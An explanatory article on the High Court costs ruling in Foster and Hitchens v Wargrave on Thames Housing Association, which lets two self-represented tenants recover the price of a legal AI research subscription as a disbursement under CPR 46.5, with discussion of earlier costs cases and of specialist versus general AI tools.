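# The High Court ruling that let two self-represented tenants recover the cost of an AI legal research tool

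## The tenants' case and the rules on who pays for it

*Foster and Hitchens v Wargrave on Thames Housing Association Ltd* is a decision of the High Court of England and Wales on whether people who represent themselves can recover the price of an AI research tool from the losing side. On 19 November 2026, Mr Justice Sweeting ordered the housing association to pay Linda Foster and Richard Hitchens £1,488, the full price of a year's subscription to a specialist legal AI tool, which is built for legal research or drafting, unlike a general chatbot. The two tenants, both in their seventies, had no lawyer and used the tool in their successful appeal against a possession order. The judge also cut their claim for their own time.

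### The electricity charge and the possession order

Wargrave on Thames Housing Association is a not-for-profit landlord that lets homes to social tenants in the Berkshire village of Wargrave. According to Inside Housing's *Two residents in their 70s use AI to successfully appeal possession order*, Foster and Hitchens held an assured shorthold tenancy, which Parliament created in the Housing Act 1988. They paid rent and a service charge, plus separate charges for electricity and water.

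The tenants believed that the underfloor heating in their flat was unsafe, so they stopped using it. They also stopped paying the electricity charge. Whether they could withhold it depended on what it covered. If it covered only the electricity for their own heating, they had a good reason to query the bill. The association argued that it also covered electricity for the communal areas. On that view, the tenants owed money whether or not they used their heating, and they had broken the tenancy agreement by not paying.

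The association brought possession proceedings, in which a landlord asks the court for the return of the property. A circuit judge in the County Court heard the case first, found the tenants, Foster and Hitchens, in breach of the agreement, and made a suspended possession order (Rose, 2026, *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool*). Such an order gives the landlord a right to the property but delays eviction for as long as the tenants keep to conditions that the court sets, which usually means paying off what they owe in instalments. Foster and Hitchens could therefore stay, but they could lose their home without a second trial if they broke the conditions.

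### The subscription

The tenants decided to appeal, but they had no lawyer. The judge heard that they were pensioners who could not get legal aid (state funding for legal help) or afford to pay for advice, according to *AI and Legal Costs*, an article by a barrister who writes about AI in the courts (Lee, 2026).

They borrowed money from Hitchens's brother to buy a twelve-month subscription to an AI service at £124 a month, or £1,488 in total. The provider's name does not appear in the press coverage, and Rose refers only to an unnamed legal research tool. Lee adds that the tenants chose the provider's specialist legal agent. An agent is a program built on a language model that can work through a task in several steps, for example by searching for material, reading what it finds and drafting from it. The tenants used theirs to find authorities (the earlier court decisions and legislation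 that support a legal argument), research the law more generally and prepare their submissions to the court.

The tenants took out the subscription specifically for these proceedings, so nobody had to divide the price between the case and other uses. They also paid for a product made for legal work when general chatbots were available for free. Sweeting J ("J" means "Mr Justice") mentioned both points when he explained why the full sum was reasonable and proportionate.

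### The point of contract

On appeal, the tenants asked the High Court to decide a narrow question of law about what a few words in the tenancy agreement meant. English judges interpret a contract by asking what a reasonable person with the background knowledge of both parties would have taken the words to mean, not what either side privately intended. An appeal of this kind suits people without a lawyer better than most, because it involves no witnesses to question and no expert evidence on, say, the safety of a heating system. But it still requires legal research and a written argument that a judge can follow.

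Sweeting J decided the point for the tenants. The agreement provided for a service charge, which paid for communal services, and a separate electricity charge. Inside Housing quotes the judge as saying that the cost of electricity for the communal parts and services "did not fall within the scope of that separate electricity charge". The sums in dispute were therefore "not wholly recoverable" under the clause the association had relied on.

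That last phrase leaves room for some of the disputed money to have been due, presumably whatever related to the supply to the flat itself. The judge held that the association could not use this charge to pass on the cost of lighting a shared hallway. In the passages that Inside Housing quotes, he did not say that it could never pass on that cost. The tenants had not shown that they owed nothing, but they did not need to. The association had gone to court saying that they were in breach for not paying the electricity charge and that the charge covered communal areas, and it was wrong about what the charge covered.

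The two sides then settled most of the remaining issues. They agreed that the possession order could not stand and that the tenants should recover their costs. They could not agree on the amount, in particular whether it should include the AI subscription.

The ruling of 19 November deals with that disagreement. It is a consequentials judgment, in which a judge who has already decided a case settles matters that follow from the decision. The judge had therefore decided the contract point earlier, although the exact date is uncertain. Inside Housing reported on 2 December that the tenants had won in November, but it linked to the judgment on costs.

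### Why the loser usually pays

In an English civil court, costs are the expense of running a case. They include solicitors' and barristers' fees, court fees and payments to experts. They do not include whatever is in dispute, such as a debt, compensation or a home. At the end of a case, the court can order one side, called the paying party, to pay the costs of the other, called the receiving party.

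The rules on who pays for a case are in the Civil Procedure Rules, which apply to the civil courts of England and Wales. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own courts and rules, so the ruling in *Foster and Hitchens* does not decide what would happen to a similar claim there.

Under Part 44 of the Civil Procedure Rules, the judge has discretion over costs, but the general rule is that the unsuccessful party pays the successful party's costs. The usual justification is that people who have to go to court to establish their rights, or to fight off a bad claim, should not end up poorer for it. The prospect of paying two sets of lawyers also gives both sides a reason to settle and to drop points they are likely to lose. A judge can depart from the general rule, for instance where the winner succeeded on only part of the case, behaved badly during it or turned down a sensible offer. In the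 United States, each side ordinarily pays its own lawyers' fees, whoever wins.

Under the English rule, people without a lawyer may have to pay for their opponent's solicitors and barrister if they lose, but can claim much less for their own work if they win, because they have no lawyers' bill to pass on. Foster and Hitchens risked having to pay the other side's costs when they appealed.

When a court orders one party to pay another's costs and they cannot agree a figure, the court assesses how much of the claimed amount the paying party must pay. In a short or simple case, the judge who heard it usually makes a summary assessment immediately, using a brief schedule of what each side spent. In a larger case, the receiving party prepares a full bill, the paying party writes out its objections, and a specialist costs judge reviews the items in a separate procedure called detailed assessment.

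Either way, an expense must normally be reasonable, meaning that it was sensible to incur and sensible in amount, and proportionate, meaning that its size fits what was at stake. On the standard basis, which courts usually apply, the court gives the paying party the benefit of any doubt and can refuse a disproportionate expense even if the work was necessary. Winners with lawyers therefore seldom recover everything they spent.

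### What a litigant in person can claim

A litigant in person is someone who conducts their court case without a lawyer. For a long time, litigants in person could recover money they had paid out, such as court fees, but nothing for their own work. A solicitor who acted in his own case could also charge for his time. The Court of Appeal confirmed that difference in *Buckland v Watts*, and Parliament removed most of it with the Litigants in Person (Costs and Expenses) Act 1975.

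The Act lets a court allow a litigant in person a sum for work done on the case as well as for expenses and losses. Caddick (2025) notes in *Costs*, an article for practising lawyers, that the Act has been the basis of such claims for 50 years. Caddick also warns that many litigants in person do not appreciate how complex the process is, and that judges still expect them to follow the rules. A litigant in person must still set out the claim properly and justify each item.

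The detailed rule is CPR 46.5. It applies whenever a court orders someone else to pay the costs of a litigant in person, and it works by comparison. The court imagines that a legal representative (a solicitor, barrister or other authorised person) had run the case, and asks what it would then have allowed. The litigant in person can recover costs under three limbs:

- **Work and disbursements.** The court allows the same categories of work, and the same categories of disbursement, as it would have allowed if a legal representative had done the work or made the payment on the litigant's behalf. A disbursement is money paid out to someone else for a particular case and claimed as a separate item. A court fee is the plainest example.
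- **Payments for legal services.** The court allows what the litigant in person reasonably paid for legal services relating to the conduct of the proceedings. A person can run their own case and still pay a barrister to draft one document or to argue one hearing, and this limb covers the barrister's fee.
- **Help with the costs claim itself.** The court allows the cost of expert assistance in assessing what the claim for costs is worth.

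Litigants who can prove that they lost money by working on their own case, such as a self-employed plumber who turned down jobs, recover that loss for the time reasonably spent. Everyone else gets a fixed hourly rate, which is far below what solicitors charge. Foster and Hitchens also claimed for their time, but they were much less successful with that claim than with the one for the subscription.

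CPR 46.5 also caps what a litigant in person can recover, apart from disbursements, at two-thirds of what the court would have allowed if a legal representative had acted. For example, if a court would have allowed a solicitor £9,000 for the work on an appeal and £500 for the court fee, a litigant in person who did the same work can recover at most £6,000 for it, plus the full £500. If the hours reasonably spent come to only £2,500 at the fixed rate, the award for the work is £2,500, because that is below the cap.

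The cap applies to payments for legal services but not to disbursements. For a claim as small as £1,488, how an expense is classified may make little difference, but in a case with higher spending it could determine how much of the money a litigant recovers.

The comparison with a legal representative also caused the tenants a more difficult problem. Solicitors do not bill clients separately for overheads, the general costs of being able to do the work, such as office rent and the law library. They recover them through their hourly rates. If a subscription to a research tool is an overhead like the library, a solicitor could not have claimed it as a separate item, and a litigant in person, whose claim follows the solicitor's, would seem to be in the same position. The association argued that the subscription was an overhead. The tenants' first argument was that it was a payment for legal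 services. Sweeting J, who had no earlier decision directly on the point, accepted neither description and allowed the £1,488 as a disbursement.

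## Legal service, disbursement or overhead: what kind of expense the subscription was

Rose reports that Sweeting J had no direct authority on the subscription. But the Court of Appeal, whose decisions bind the High Court, had decided cases about litigants who paid a debt collector, a tax adviser or a Jersey law firm for help. Costs judges also had a settled practice on which expenses a solicitor can list separately on a bill. The argument over the £1,488 was about how these older rules apply when the help comes from software.

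### The three categories

Under CPR 46.5, the court has to classify an expense before asking whether it was reasonable and proportionate. The classification determines whether the court can allow the expense at all and whether the two-thirds cap applies.

The rules do not define "legal services", but the Court of Appeal has limited the phrase to help that a lawyer provides or supervises. According to the Legal Action Group, a charity that publishes guides for legal aid lawyers, disbursements in criminal legal aid are properly incurred out-of-pocket expenses that the lawyer could otherwise have charged to the client.

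Solicitors recover their overheads through their hourly rates, but most litigants in person receive a fixed rate that stays the same whatever they spent to do the work. If the court treats one of their expenses as an overhead, they bear it themselves.

| Category | Example | What a litigant in person recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for legal services | A barrister's fee for drafting one document | The sum reasonably paid, subject to the two-thirds cap |
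| Disbursement | A court fee | The full sum, if reasonable and proportionate, with no cap |
| Overhead | A law library | Nothing as a separate item |

Suppose a court would have allowed a solicitor £3,000 for a short appeal, which puts the cap at £2,000. A litigant in person claims £900 for time at the fixed rate and has also spent £1,488 on a research tool. If the tool is a disbursement, the litigant recovers both sums, £2,388 in all. If it is a payment for legal services, the cap applies to the total and the litigant recovers £2,000. If it is an overhead, the litigant recovers £900.

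### Whether the tenants had paid for legal services

The tenants' first argument was that the subscription was a payment for legal services. The wording of CPR 46.5 gave this some support, because it does not state who must supply the services. If the tenants had paid a junior barrister to find the authorities and draft the submissions, they could have claimed the fee as a payment for legal services.

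Sweeting J rejected the argument. In the passage that Rose quotes, he described the subscription as "expenditure incurred by the appellants in carrying out their own legal work". On this view, Foster and Hitchens bought a tool and did the work themselves. They still had to decide what to argue and present it in court. A litigant who buys a textbook on housing law is in much the same position, since the publisher is not acting as their lawyer.

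The judge's reason concerns what the tenants bought, whereas in earlier cases the courts had mostly asked who supplied the help. Mrs Justice Yip reviewed those cases in the High Court's *Damian Delia Francois v London Borough of Waltham Forest* (2024), beginning with *United Building and Plumbing Contractors v Kajla* (2002). In *Kajla*, a claimant without a lawyer had paid a debt collector for assistance and could not recover the fees from the other side. Lord Justice Tuckey, a Court of Appeal judge, said that legal services meant services "provided by or under the supervision of a lawyer".

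### *Agassi v Robinson*

The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Agassi v Robinson (Inspector of Taxes) (No. 2)* (2005). The tennis player Andre Agassi lived in the United States, and his company had endorsement contracts with Nike and Head, neither of which had a tax presence in the UK. The UK tax authorities wanted income tax on payments connected with his activities as a sportsman in the UK. Agassi lost before the Special Commissioners, who heard tax appeals at the time, and in the High Court, but won on the tax point in the Court of Appeal in November 2004. The House of Lords reversed the tax decision in 2006, but courts still follow the Court of Appeal's separate ruling on costs.

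Agassi had no solicitor and instead used Tenon Media, a firm of tax experts that had acted for him for many years. Christopher Mills of Tenon belonged to the Chartered Institute of Taxation, whose members could instruct a barrister directly under a scheme called Licensed Access. Agassi thought this more efficient than hiring solicitors. The appeal was about a short point of statutory interpretation, with no evidence to collect or witnesses to call. Tenon already knew his affairs and had briefed the barristers at the first hearing. When Agassi won, he claimed Tenon's fees from the Revenue.

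The Revenue objected in principle. The decision would affect many other advisers who had no right to conduct litigation, so the court invited the Bar Council and the Law Society, which represent barristers and solicitors, to make submissions.

The court first held that Agassi was a litigant in person, even though a barrister had argued his appeal. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Agassi v Robinson (HMIT) [2005] EWCA Civ 1507* (2006), a summary of the case, explains that a party can have a barrister to speak in court and still be a litigant in person for the conduct of the litigation, which includes steps such as issuing proceedings. An adviser who takes those steps without authorisation acts unlawfully, and nobody can recover the cost. The judges found no sign that Tenon had done so. Agassi had therefore paid for lawful help, and the court only had to decide how much of the cost, if any,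 the Revenue had to pay.

As Yip J explains in the High Court's judgment in *Francois*, Agassi could not recover Tenon's fees as payments for legal services. He also claimed them as a disbursement under what was then CPR 48.6 and is now CPR 46.5. The rule allowed him the same categories of disbursement as a legal representative, and he could argue that a solicitor with a difficult tax case might well have paid Tenon for help.

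The court asked what legal representatives normally pay others to do. It refused to speculate about what some solicitor might have done, which it called a "fanciful hypothesis". If Agassi had paid for work that a solicitor would normally do personally, the payment was not a disbursement, whoever had done the work. The judges illustrated this with an 1897 case, *In re Pomeroy & Tanner*, in which a country solicitor had hired a London solicitor as an agent and passed on the agent's fees as a lump sum. The judge in that case held that the agent had done part of the country solicitor's own work, so the country solicitor had to itemise it in the bill like the rest.

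Most of what Tenon did was work of this kind. Agassi could not recover the cost of Tenon's general assistance to the barristers, because a solicitor on the case would have provided it. The court left open whether he could recover some of the rest. Mills had specialist knowledge of an obscure area of tax, and when he discussed the issues with the barristers or helped with the skeleton argument (the written outline of a party's case), he may have done work that a solicitor would not normally do. In that role he resembled an expert, whose fee is a disbursement.

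According to Chartered Accountants Ireland, the judges accepted that tax advisers such as Tenon often know far more tax law than solicitors do, and wanted them to go on using Licensed Access. The decision limited only how much of the advisers' fees a winning litigant could recover from the loser. The judges also suggested that the Chartered Institute of Taxation could apply for the power to authorise its members to conduct litigation. A litigant could then recover a member's reasonable fees as payments for legal services, so a change in the adviser's professional status would change how the same advice was classified.

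### Foreign lawyers, lapsed barristers and AI companies

Later courts applied this approach strictly. In *Campbell v Campbell*, a litigant in person claimed £3,030 for a Jersey lawyer's work reviewing documents and helping to draft witness statements for a case in England. In the first decision, summarised in Maitland Chambers' *Richard Campbell v Robert Campbell (2016)*, David Foxton QC, sitting as a deputy High Court judge, saw no material difference between the Jersey lawyer and Agassi's tax adviser. Both had useful knowledge, but neither had authority to conduct litigation in England. He disallowed the fees, although he would otherwise have found them reasonable and proportionate.

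The Court of Appeal agreed in 2018. Newey LJ held that the lawyer must be someone a court can expect to be competent in English proceedings, and that a foreign lawyer is not. The Association of Costs Lawyers' *CA upholds ruling that LiP is unable to recover costs* also reports the policy behind the decision, which is that people who help with litigation in England and Wales should be qualified, regulated and insured there.

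Even an English barrister can fall outside the limb. In *Francois*, a barrister forgot to renew his practising certificate and so had none from 1 to 17 May 2017. The claimant asked for £3,200 in fees, but the High Court upheld an award of £894, which covered only the work the barrister did while he held a certificate. Yip J put a barrister without a certificate in the same position as the debt collector, the tax adviser and the foreign lawyer.

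If a barrister whose certificate has lapsed for two weeks does not provide legal services under CPR 46.5, a software company can hardly do so by selling access to a language model. So the tenants would probably have lost this argument even if Sweeting J had thought the agent did their legal work for them.

The two reasons could lead to different results in another case. Garfield AI is an AI-based law firm approved by the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) describes a freelancer who paid the firm about £400 and won £7,000 at Wandsworth County Court in May 2026. If someone used such a firm for part of a case and otherwise acted in person, there would be a much stronger argument for treating the fee as a payment for legal services than there is for the price of a research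 tool, because the client would be paying a regulated law firm for legal work.

### The housing association's argument

The tenants now needed the court to treat the subscription as a disbursement. The association said that it was an overhead. Under CPR 46.5, that argument depends on two premises:

1. A litigant in person can recover only those categories of disbursement that the court would have allowed if a legal representative had made the payment.
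2. A legal representative's subscription to a research tool is an overhead, so the court would not have allowed it as a disbursement.

If both are true without qualification, the court cannot order the association to pay, even if the tenants used the tool well and the price was modest. Similarly, it made no difference in *Campbell* that the Jersey lawyer's fees were reasonable.

According to Rose, the association also told the judge that allowing the claim would be "an unwarranted extension of the categories of recoverable litigation expense", with wider implications for cases that involve litigants in person. The objection is partly about authority, since judges apply the costs rules rather than write them, and partly practical. Litigants in person buy many things that help them run a case, such as a laptop, a printer, a broadband connection or a textbook. If a research subscription is recoverable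 because it was useful, it is not obvious why the others are not. This matters to a social landlord that regularly goes to court against tenants without lawyers.

### Whether litigants in person can recover only what a lawyer could

The first premise closely follows the wording of the rule, and in *Agassi* the Court of Appeal treated the phrase "the same categories" as a real limit on recoverable costs.

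The word "categories" allows some flexibility. An older version of the rule referred to the costs that the court would have allowed if a lawyer had done the work or made the payment. *Litigants in person* (2004), the version in force from October of that year, uses the word "categories", so a litigant does not have to show that a lawyer would have made the exact payment. For example, if solicitors commonly pay surveyors for reports, a litigant in person can claim for a surveyor's report even if a solicitor would have chosen another surveyor or managed without one.

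At a later stage of the *Campbell* litigation, the claimant wanted to know whether he could recover the cost of solicitors who would advise him without taking over the case. Local Government Lawyer's *LiPS and costs budgeting* reports that Master Marsh (a judge who deals mainly with procedure) saw no reason to read CPR 46.5(3) so narrowly that it would prevent a litigant from recovering the cost of assistance. But he was talking about help from qualified lawyers, so his remark gives only limited support to a claim for software.

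The first premise is therefore correct, but it does not settle how broadly to describe a category of expense. If the category is "subscriptions to legal research services", a solicitor would ordinarily recover nothing and the tenants lose. Solicitors do recover payments for "technology bought from an outside supplier for use in one case", so the tenants have an argument if that is the category. CPR 46.5 gives no guidance on which description to use.

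### Whether a research subscription is always an overhead

The second premise is true of most law firms, which subscribe to a legal database for all their lawyers and use it on hundreds of cases. Courts also expect solicitors to know the law in their field, so a paying party can often object even to the time a solicitor spent on routine research.

Under English costs law, however, whether an expense counts as an overhead can depend on the circumstances. Practice Direction 47, which supplements the rules on detailed assessment, covers several everyday expenses of a solicitor's office. The court will not generally allow the cost of postage, couriers or outgoing telephone calls, but it can make an exception if the circumstances are unusual or the cost is unusually heavy. Similarly, a solicitor who has had to copy an exceptional number of documents can ask for the cost, but must state in the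 bill how many copies the firm made and why. Solicitors cannot claim for local travel, usually meaning within ten miles of the court, but they can claim for longer journeys.

Practice Direction 47 has no equivalent provision for research tools, but its treatment of copying shows that the same expense can be an overhead in one case and a separate item in another. A solicitor who photocopies a few letters is making ordinary use of the office copier, but ten thousand pages copied for a single trial are a cost of that trial, and it would be unfair to spread it over the firm's other clients.

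Judges still use a nineteenth-century test from *Re Remnant* to decide what counts as a disbursement. A payment is a professional disbursement if a solicitor has a professional duty to make it, or if the general and established custom of the profession treats it as one. Senior Costs Judge Hurst considered this test in *Woollard v Fowler*, which the National Archives lists as the Weston Super Mare County Court's *Choudhury v Kingston Hospital NHS Trust* (2006).

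The solicitors in *Woollard* had used an agency to obtain a surgeon's report and medical records. The agency charged £160 for its own services on top of the surgeon's £275 fee, and added £25 plus VAT to the cost of each of two sets of records. The defendant argued that the agency had done solicitors' work, such as choosing the expert, making the appointment and checking the report, and that under *Agassi* its charges therefore could not be recovered as a disbursement.

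Hurst disagreed. In his view, the Court of Appeal in *Agassi* had asked only whether a solicitor, if Agassi had hired one, would have gone on to instruct Tenon, and had not tried to define a disbursement. Solicitors did constantly instruct medical agencies, and an industry representative told him that agencies supplied between 300,000 and 400,000 reports a year. The agency's charge was not strictly a professional disbursement under *Re Remnant*, but Hurst held that it should be treated as one by general and established custom. The arrangement also saved money, since the agency charged £547.46 and calculated that the same report and records would have cost £628.74 if a solicitor had done the work.

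*Woollard* helps the tenants because it treated the agency's fee as a disbursement even though solicitors could have obtained the medical records themselves. An expense can therefore be a disbursement even if it overlaps with lawyers' work. But Hurst relied on an established custom, and the tenants would find it hard to prove a similar custom for legal research subscriptions, whose cost English firms have usually borne themselves.

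### The comparison with disclosure platforms

As Rose reports, Sweeting J held that the use of AI did not create a new category of disbursement. The court had to ask whether the expense was properly a disbursement and, if so, whether the litigant had incurred it reasonably and proportionately to conduct the litigation. He noted that courts had taken the same approach to earlier technology, such as electronic disclosure platforms and document management systems.

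Disclosure is the stage of a case when each side tells the other which relevant documents it has. A large commercial dispute may involve millions of emails and files. The solicitors usually pay a specialist company to load them onto a platform, where the legal team can search them, remove duplicates and mark the ones that matter. The company typically charges by the amount of data and the number of months it is stored. Firms commonly claim these charges as disbursements, although junior lawyers once did much of the sorting by hand.

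The tenants' subscription resembles such a platform in several ways. They bought it from an outside supplier for one case, and its whole price related to that case. It also supported legal work that people remained responsible for.

A platform, however, holds the documents of a particular dispute, so its cost rises with the size of the case. A research tool gives access to general legal materials, and a subscriber can use it on any number of cases for the same monthly price, which makes it more like a library. A law firm could also more easily handle a small case without a platform supplier than handle any case without legal research.

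The judge's other example, document management systems, shows that the type of technology does not determine whether an expense is an overhead or a disbursement. The cost of a system that stores all of a firm's client files is an overhead. But if the firm pays an outside company to set up a separate system for one very large trial, it has a good argument that the cost is a disbursement. The comparison therefore supports the tenants only because of how they bought and used the tool. It would not help a solicitor who wanted to charge an opponent for a share of the firm's general AI subscription.

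### Whether the judge's answer meets the first premise

Sweeting J's approach is a good answer to the warning about an "unwarranted extension". If the ordinary test applies, a litigant who claims for a laptop or a broadband connection still has to show that it was an expense of the case, not of everyday life. Sweeting J also stressed that litigants in person would not automatically recover the price of an AI subscription.

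It is less clear that he fully answered the first premise. The ordinary test requires the court to decide whether the expense is a disbursement, so saying that the test applies does not explain why this expense was one.

One explanation is that the tenants had no legal practice. If a solicitor could claim the cost of a library separately as well as through the hourly rate, the paying party would pay for it twice. It would also be hard to work out how much of that cost belonged to any one case. Neither problem arose here, because Foster and Hitchens had only one case and the fixed rate for their time did not include the price of the tool. Sweeting J did not put the point this way in the passages that Rose quotes, but he took into account that the tenants had bought the subscription specifically for the litigation.

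This explains why the subscription was not an overhead for the tenants. But CPR 46.5 requires a comparison with a legal representative, who normally does have a practice. A solicitor running this appeal would probably have used a research service the firm already paid for, and could not have listed it on the bill. On a strict reading, the rule allows the tenants only what a legal representative could have recovered, so their different circumstances are irrelevant.

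The judge thought it would be "an odd outcome" if professionals could use their standing AI resources while litigants in person were in effect prevented from using similar tools. This argument rests on equality of arms, the principle that each side should have a fair chance to present its case. It has limits as an argument about the wording of the rule, because the Court of Appeal has accepted odd outcomes under the same rule before. Agassi could not recover most of the fees of an adviser better suited to the case than a solicitor. In *Campbell*, according to Yip J's account in *Francois*, Newey LJ said that arguments about access to justice did not help the litigant.

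*Agassi* also creates a more specific difficulty, because solicitors normally do legal research and drafting themselves. If the tenants paid for an agent to do that work, the payment looks like Tenon's fees and is not a disbursement. The tenants can reply that they did the work and only used the agent as a tool, which is how the judge described it when he rejected their first argument. But a law library is also a tool for legal research, and it is an overhead. The tenants therefore had to show that the subscription was neither a substitute for a lawyer's work nor a general cost of doing such work. The disclosure platform is a useful comparison because lawyers already accept that it is neither.

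The association could also have objected on policy grounds. In *Agassi*, Dyson LJ was concerned about unqualified and unregulated people who assist with litigation, and doubted that the tests of reasonableness and proportionality would be enough to control them. The same concern could apply to software, since a company that sells legal AI tools may also have no legal qualification or regulator. The best reply is probably that the tenants made their own submissions and had to answer the judge's questions about them. A court can judge the quality of that work directly, as Sweeting J did.

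The result is easiest to reconcile with CPR 46.5 if the relevant category is technology bought from an outside supplier for one case. A sole practitioner who rarely did housing work, for example, might take out a short subscription for a single appeal, with the client's agreement, and list it as a disbursement. An opponent could dispute the item, but the solicitor would have a reasonable argument that it was not an office running cost. It is uncertain whether solicitors *normally* make such payments, which is the question the Court of Appeal asked in *Agassi*. If a higher court defined the category more narrowly, as subscriptions to legal research services, a claim like the tenants' would fail before the court considered whether £1,488 was a reasonable amount.

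## Why the full £1,488 was reasonable and proportionate

Sweeting J could still have disallowed some or all of the subscription's cost after classifying it as a disbursement. Courts often reduce disbursements, for instance when a party hires an expensive expert for a minor point. The judge allowed the full £1,488 because of a combination of facts about the appeal, the tenants and the product they had chosen, though some mattered much more than others.

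### The two tests and the benefit of the doubt

The tests for reasonableness and proportionality are both in CPR 44.3. To pass the first, the tenants had to show that it was sensible to buy a research tool at all, and that £1,488 was a sensible price for one.

An expense can be sensible to incur and still be too high. According to Solicitors Journal's *O'Sullivan v Trading 212*, the defendant's solicitors in that County Court case charged more than the guideline rates for very heavy commercial work in London, although the case came from Hull and its facts were fairly simple. The defendant was entitled to use solicitors, but the recorder (a part-time judge) thought their charges should be cut by a quarter to a half.

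Costs are proportionate if they bear a reasonable relationship to:

- the sums in issue
- the value of anything else in issue, such as the right to stay in a home
- the complexity of the litigation
- any extra work that the paying party caused by its conduct
- wider factors, such as reputation or public importance
- any extra work or expense due to the vulnerability of a party or witness.

CPR 44.4 also requires the court to consider all the circumstances, including how important the case was to the parties and how difficult or novel it was.

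On the standard basis of assessment, the paying party gets the benefit of any doubt. On the indemnity basis, the receiving party gets it and proportionality does not apply. Courts usually keep the indemnity basis for cases where the paying party behaved badly, and if an order names no basis, the standard basis applies. Sweeting J almost certainly used the standard basis, because he asked whether the expense was proportionate. Any doubt about the subscription should therefore have counted against the tenants. But in Rose's account, the judge said he was "satisfied" about the sum, which means he had no doubt left to resolve.

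The sum was small for a High Court appeal. A solicitor charging £250 an hour would bill £1,488 in just under six hours. In *Invenia Technical Computing Corporation & Anor v Matthew Hudson*, a litigant in person claimed £20,000 for an expert's fees alone. The tenants were trying to overturn a possession order, so their case differs from the cheaper example the association could have cited, in which a freelancer paid Garfield AI about £400 to recover £7,000. Computer Weekly describes Garfield AI as a service designed for unpaid invoices.

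The association might have done better to challenge the length of the subscription. If the appeal had ended after eight months, for example, the last four would have cost £496 and contributed nothing to it. But twelve months was a sensible choice if the provider sold only annual contracts or charged much more for short ones. The tenants also could not know in advance how long the appeal would take.

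### What the tenants knew when they subscribed

Sweeting J described the issues in the appeal as "primarily legal rather than factual". That made the tool useful to the tenants, because it could search for earlier decisions on how courts interpret contracts but could not have replaced an expert's report.

The association could also have relied on this fact, because a narrow point of law should need less research than a complicated one, and complexity is one of the measures of proportionality. But a short question can still be hard to answer, especially for people who have never looked up a case. The result probably depends on the legal issue, because without it, it would be difficult to explain why the tenants needed this product.

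The judge also said that the outcome had "potentially serious consequences" for the tenants, who could have lost their home. This is the main reason the expense was proportionate. The reported accounts don't say how much the unpaid electricity charge was, but if it was a few hundred pounds, £1,488 would look excessive in an ordinary debt claim. Because this case also involved a possession order, although a suspended one, the court could weigh the cost of the tool against the tenants' right to stay in their flat.

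The tenants bought the subscription only for this case, which affected the amount they recovered as well as the classification of the cost. If they had also used the tool for a second dispute or a small business, the court could still have allowed part of the price. The single purpose therefore mainly explains why they recovered the full sum rather than part of it.

The loan from Hitchens's brother seems to have added little. CPR 44.3 and 44.4 do not mention where a party found the money, and a wealthy litigant who bought the same product for the same purpose would have incurred the same expense. The loan suggests that the tenants took the decision seriously, since people with little money are less likely to borrow £1,488 for something they do not expect to use. But the claim would almost certainly have succeeded even if they had paid from savings.

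### What they did with the tool

The judge said that the material before him showed the tenants using the subscription to prepare their arguments and identify relevant authorities. The claim could easily have failed without that evidence, because a receipt proves that someone paid for a subscription but not that they used it. On the standard basis, a court that was unsure whether the tenants had used the tool for the appeal would have had to decide the point in the association's favour.

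Sweeting J also found the tenants' written and oral submissions "careful, reasonably focused and ultimately successful on the principal issue". *Hancox v Sutherland*, a recent case in the Employment Appeal Tribunal, shows why focus matters when a litigant uses AI. A claimant without a lawyer used ChatGPT to write a 300-page, 132,000-word skeleton argument and filed it two days before the hearing. According to BCLP's *EAT Guidance On The Use Of AI By Unrepresented Parties* (2026), he told the court that he did not expect the judge to read every page, and he left the other side to find the mistakes. The tribunal did not rely on the document. By comparison, the Administrative Court, which hears challenges to decisions by public bodies, limits skeleton arguments to 25 pages, according to Lancefield's *New Judicial Review Guidance Explained* (2026).

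If Foster and Hitchens had filed something similar, the association could have argued that the tool had made the appeal more expensive for everyone. It couldn't argue that because their submissions were focused. This helped their claim but probably wasn't essential to it, because a litigant can make a sensible purchase and still write a rambling argument.

The tenants' success on the main issue was a weaker reason to allow the full £1,488 than it seems. Under the general rule, they would have had no costs order to rely on if they had lost, and the parties had already agreed that they should recover their costs. Using the win again to justify a particular item comes close to counting it twice. The win may have helped the tenants recover the whole price instead of part of it, but they had that advantage as soon as the association agreed to pay.

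The judge then summed up these points by saying that the subscription made a "real contribution to the proper presentation" of the tenants' case. He could have set a stricter standard, but he did not say that the tool saved money or that the tenants would have lost without it, which nobody could prove. The phrase mostly restates the evidence of use and the quality of the submissions, and those two findings would support the result without it. A later court could treat the phrase as a separate requirement, which would make claims harder to prove than the wording of CPR 44.3 does.

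### Why the choice of a specialist tool mattered

Sweeting J also noted that the tenants, who had chosen a specialist legal agent, "did not use a general or free LLM". An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

The comparison with a free chatbot matters mainly because, if the tenants could have done their research for nothing, it is not clear why the association should pay £1,488. They could also have paid for a general chatbot. At £20 a month, for example, it would have cost £240 over the year, £1,248 less than the specialist tool. If it would have done the job equally well, the tenants would struggle to justify the difference, particularly because the association had the benefit of the doubt.

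Judges had given litigants reasons to be wary of the cheaper option. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court said that freely available tools such as ChatGPT could not do reliable legal research, one of a series of judicial warnings covered in UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026). ICLR's *Weekly Notes* (2025) reports that judges in a UK study were concerned that general-purpose systems seemed to have learned more from American than from UK law. Lancefield reports that the Administrative Court's 2026 guide also warns that AI chatbots are prone to error and expects everyone who uses AI tools, including litigants in person, to take reasonable care.

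These warnings make the tenants' choice look prudent, but they do not prove that specialist tools are more accurate. The research on that is mixed.

### How specialist and general tools compare

Many legal research products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, and a language model then writes an answer based on them. This should reduce hallucinations, in which a model presents false or unsupported material as fact, but does not eliminate them. The search can miss the right case, and the model can misread a case the search has found.

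Early results gave qualified support to the preference for specialist tools. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) summarises a Stanford University study in which Magesh and colleagues found that products from companies such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated more than 17% of the time. GPT-4, the general model in the comparison, did worse. Companies have since replaced both the products and the models, so those figures are useful only as history.

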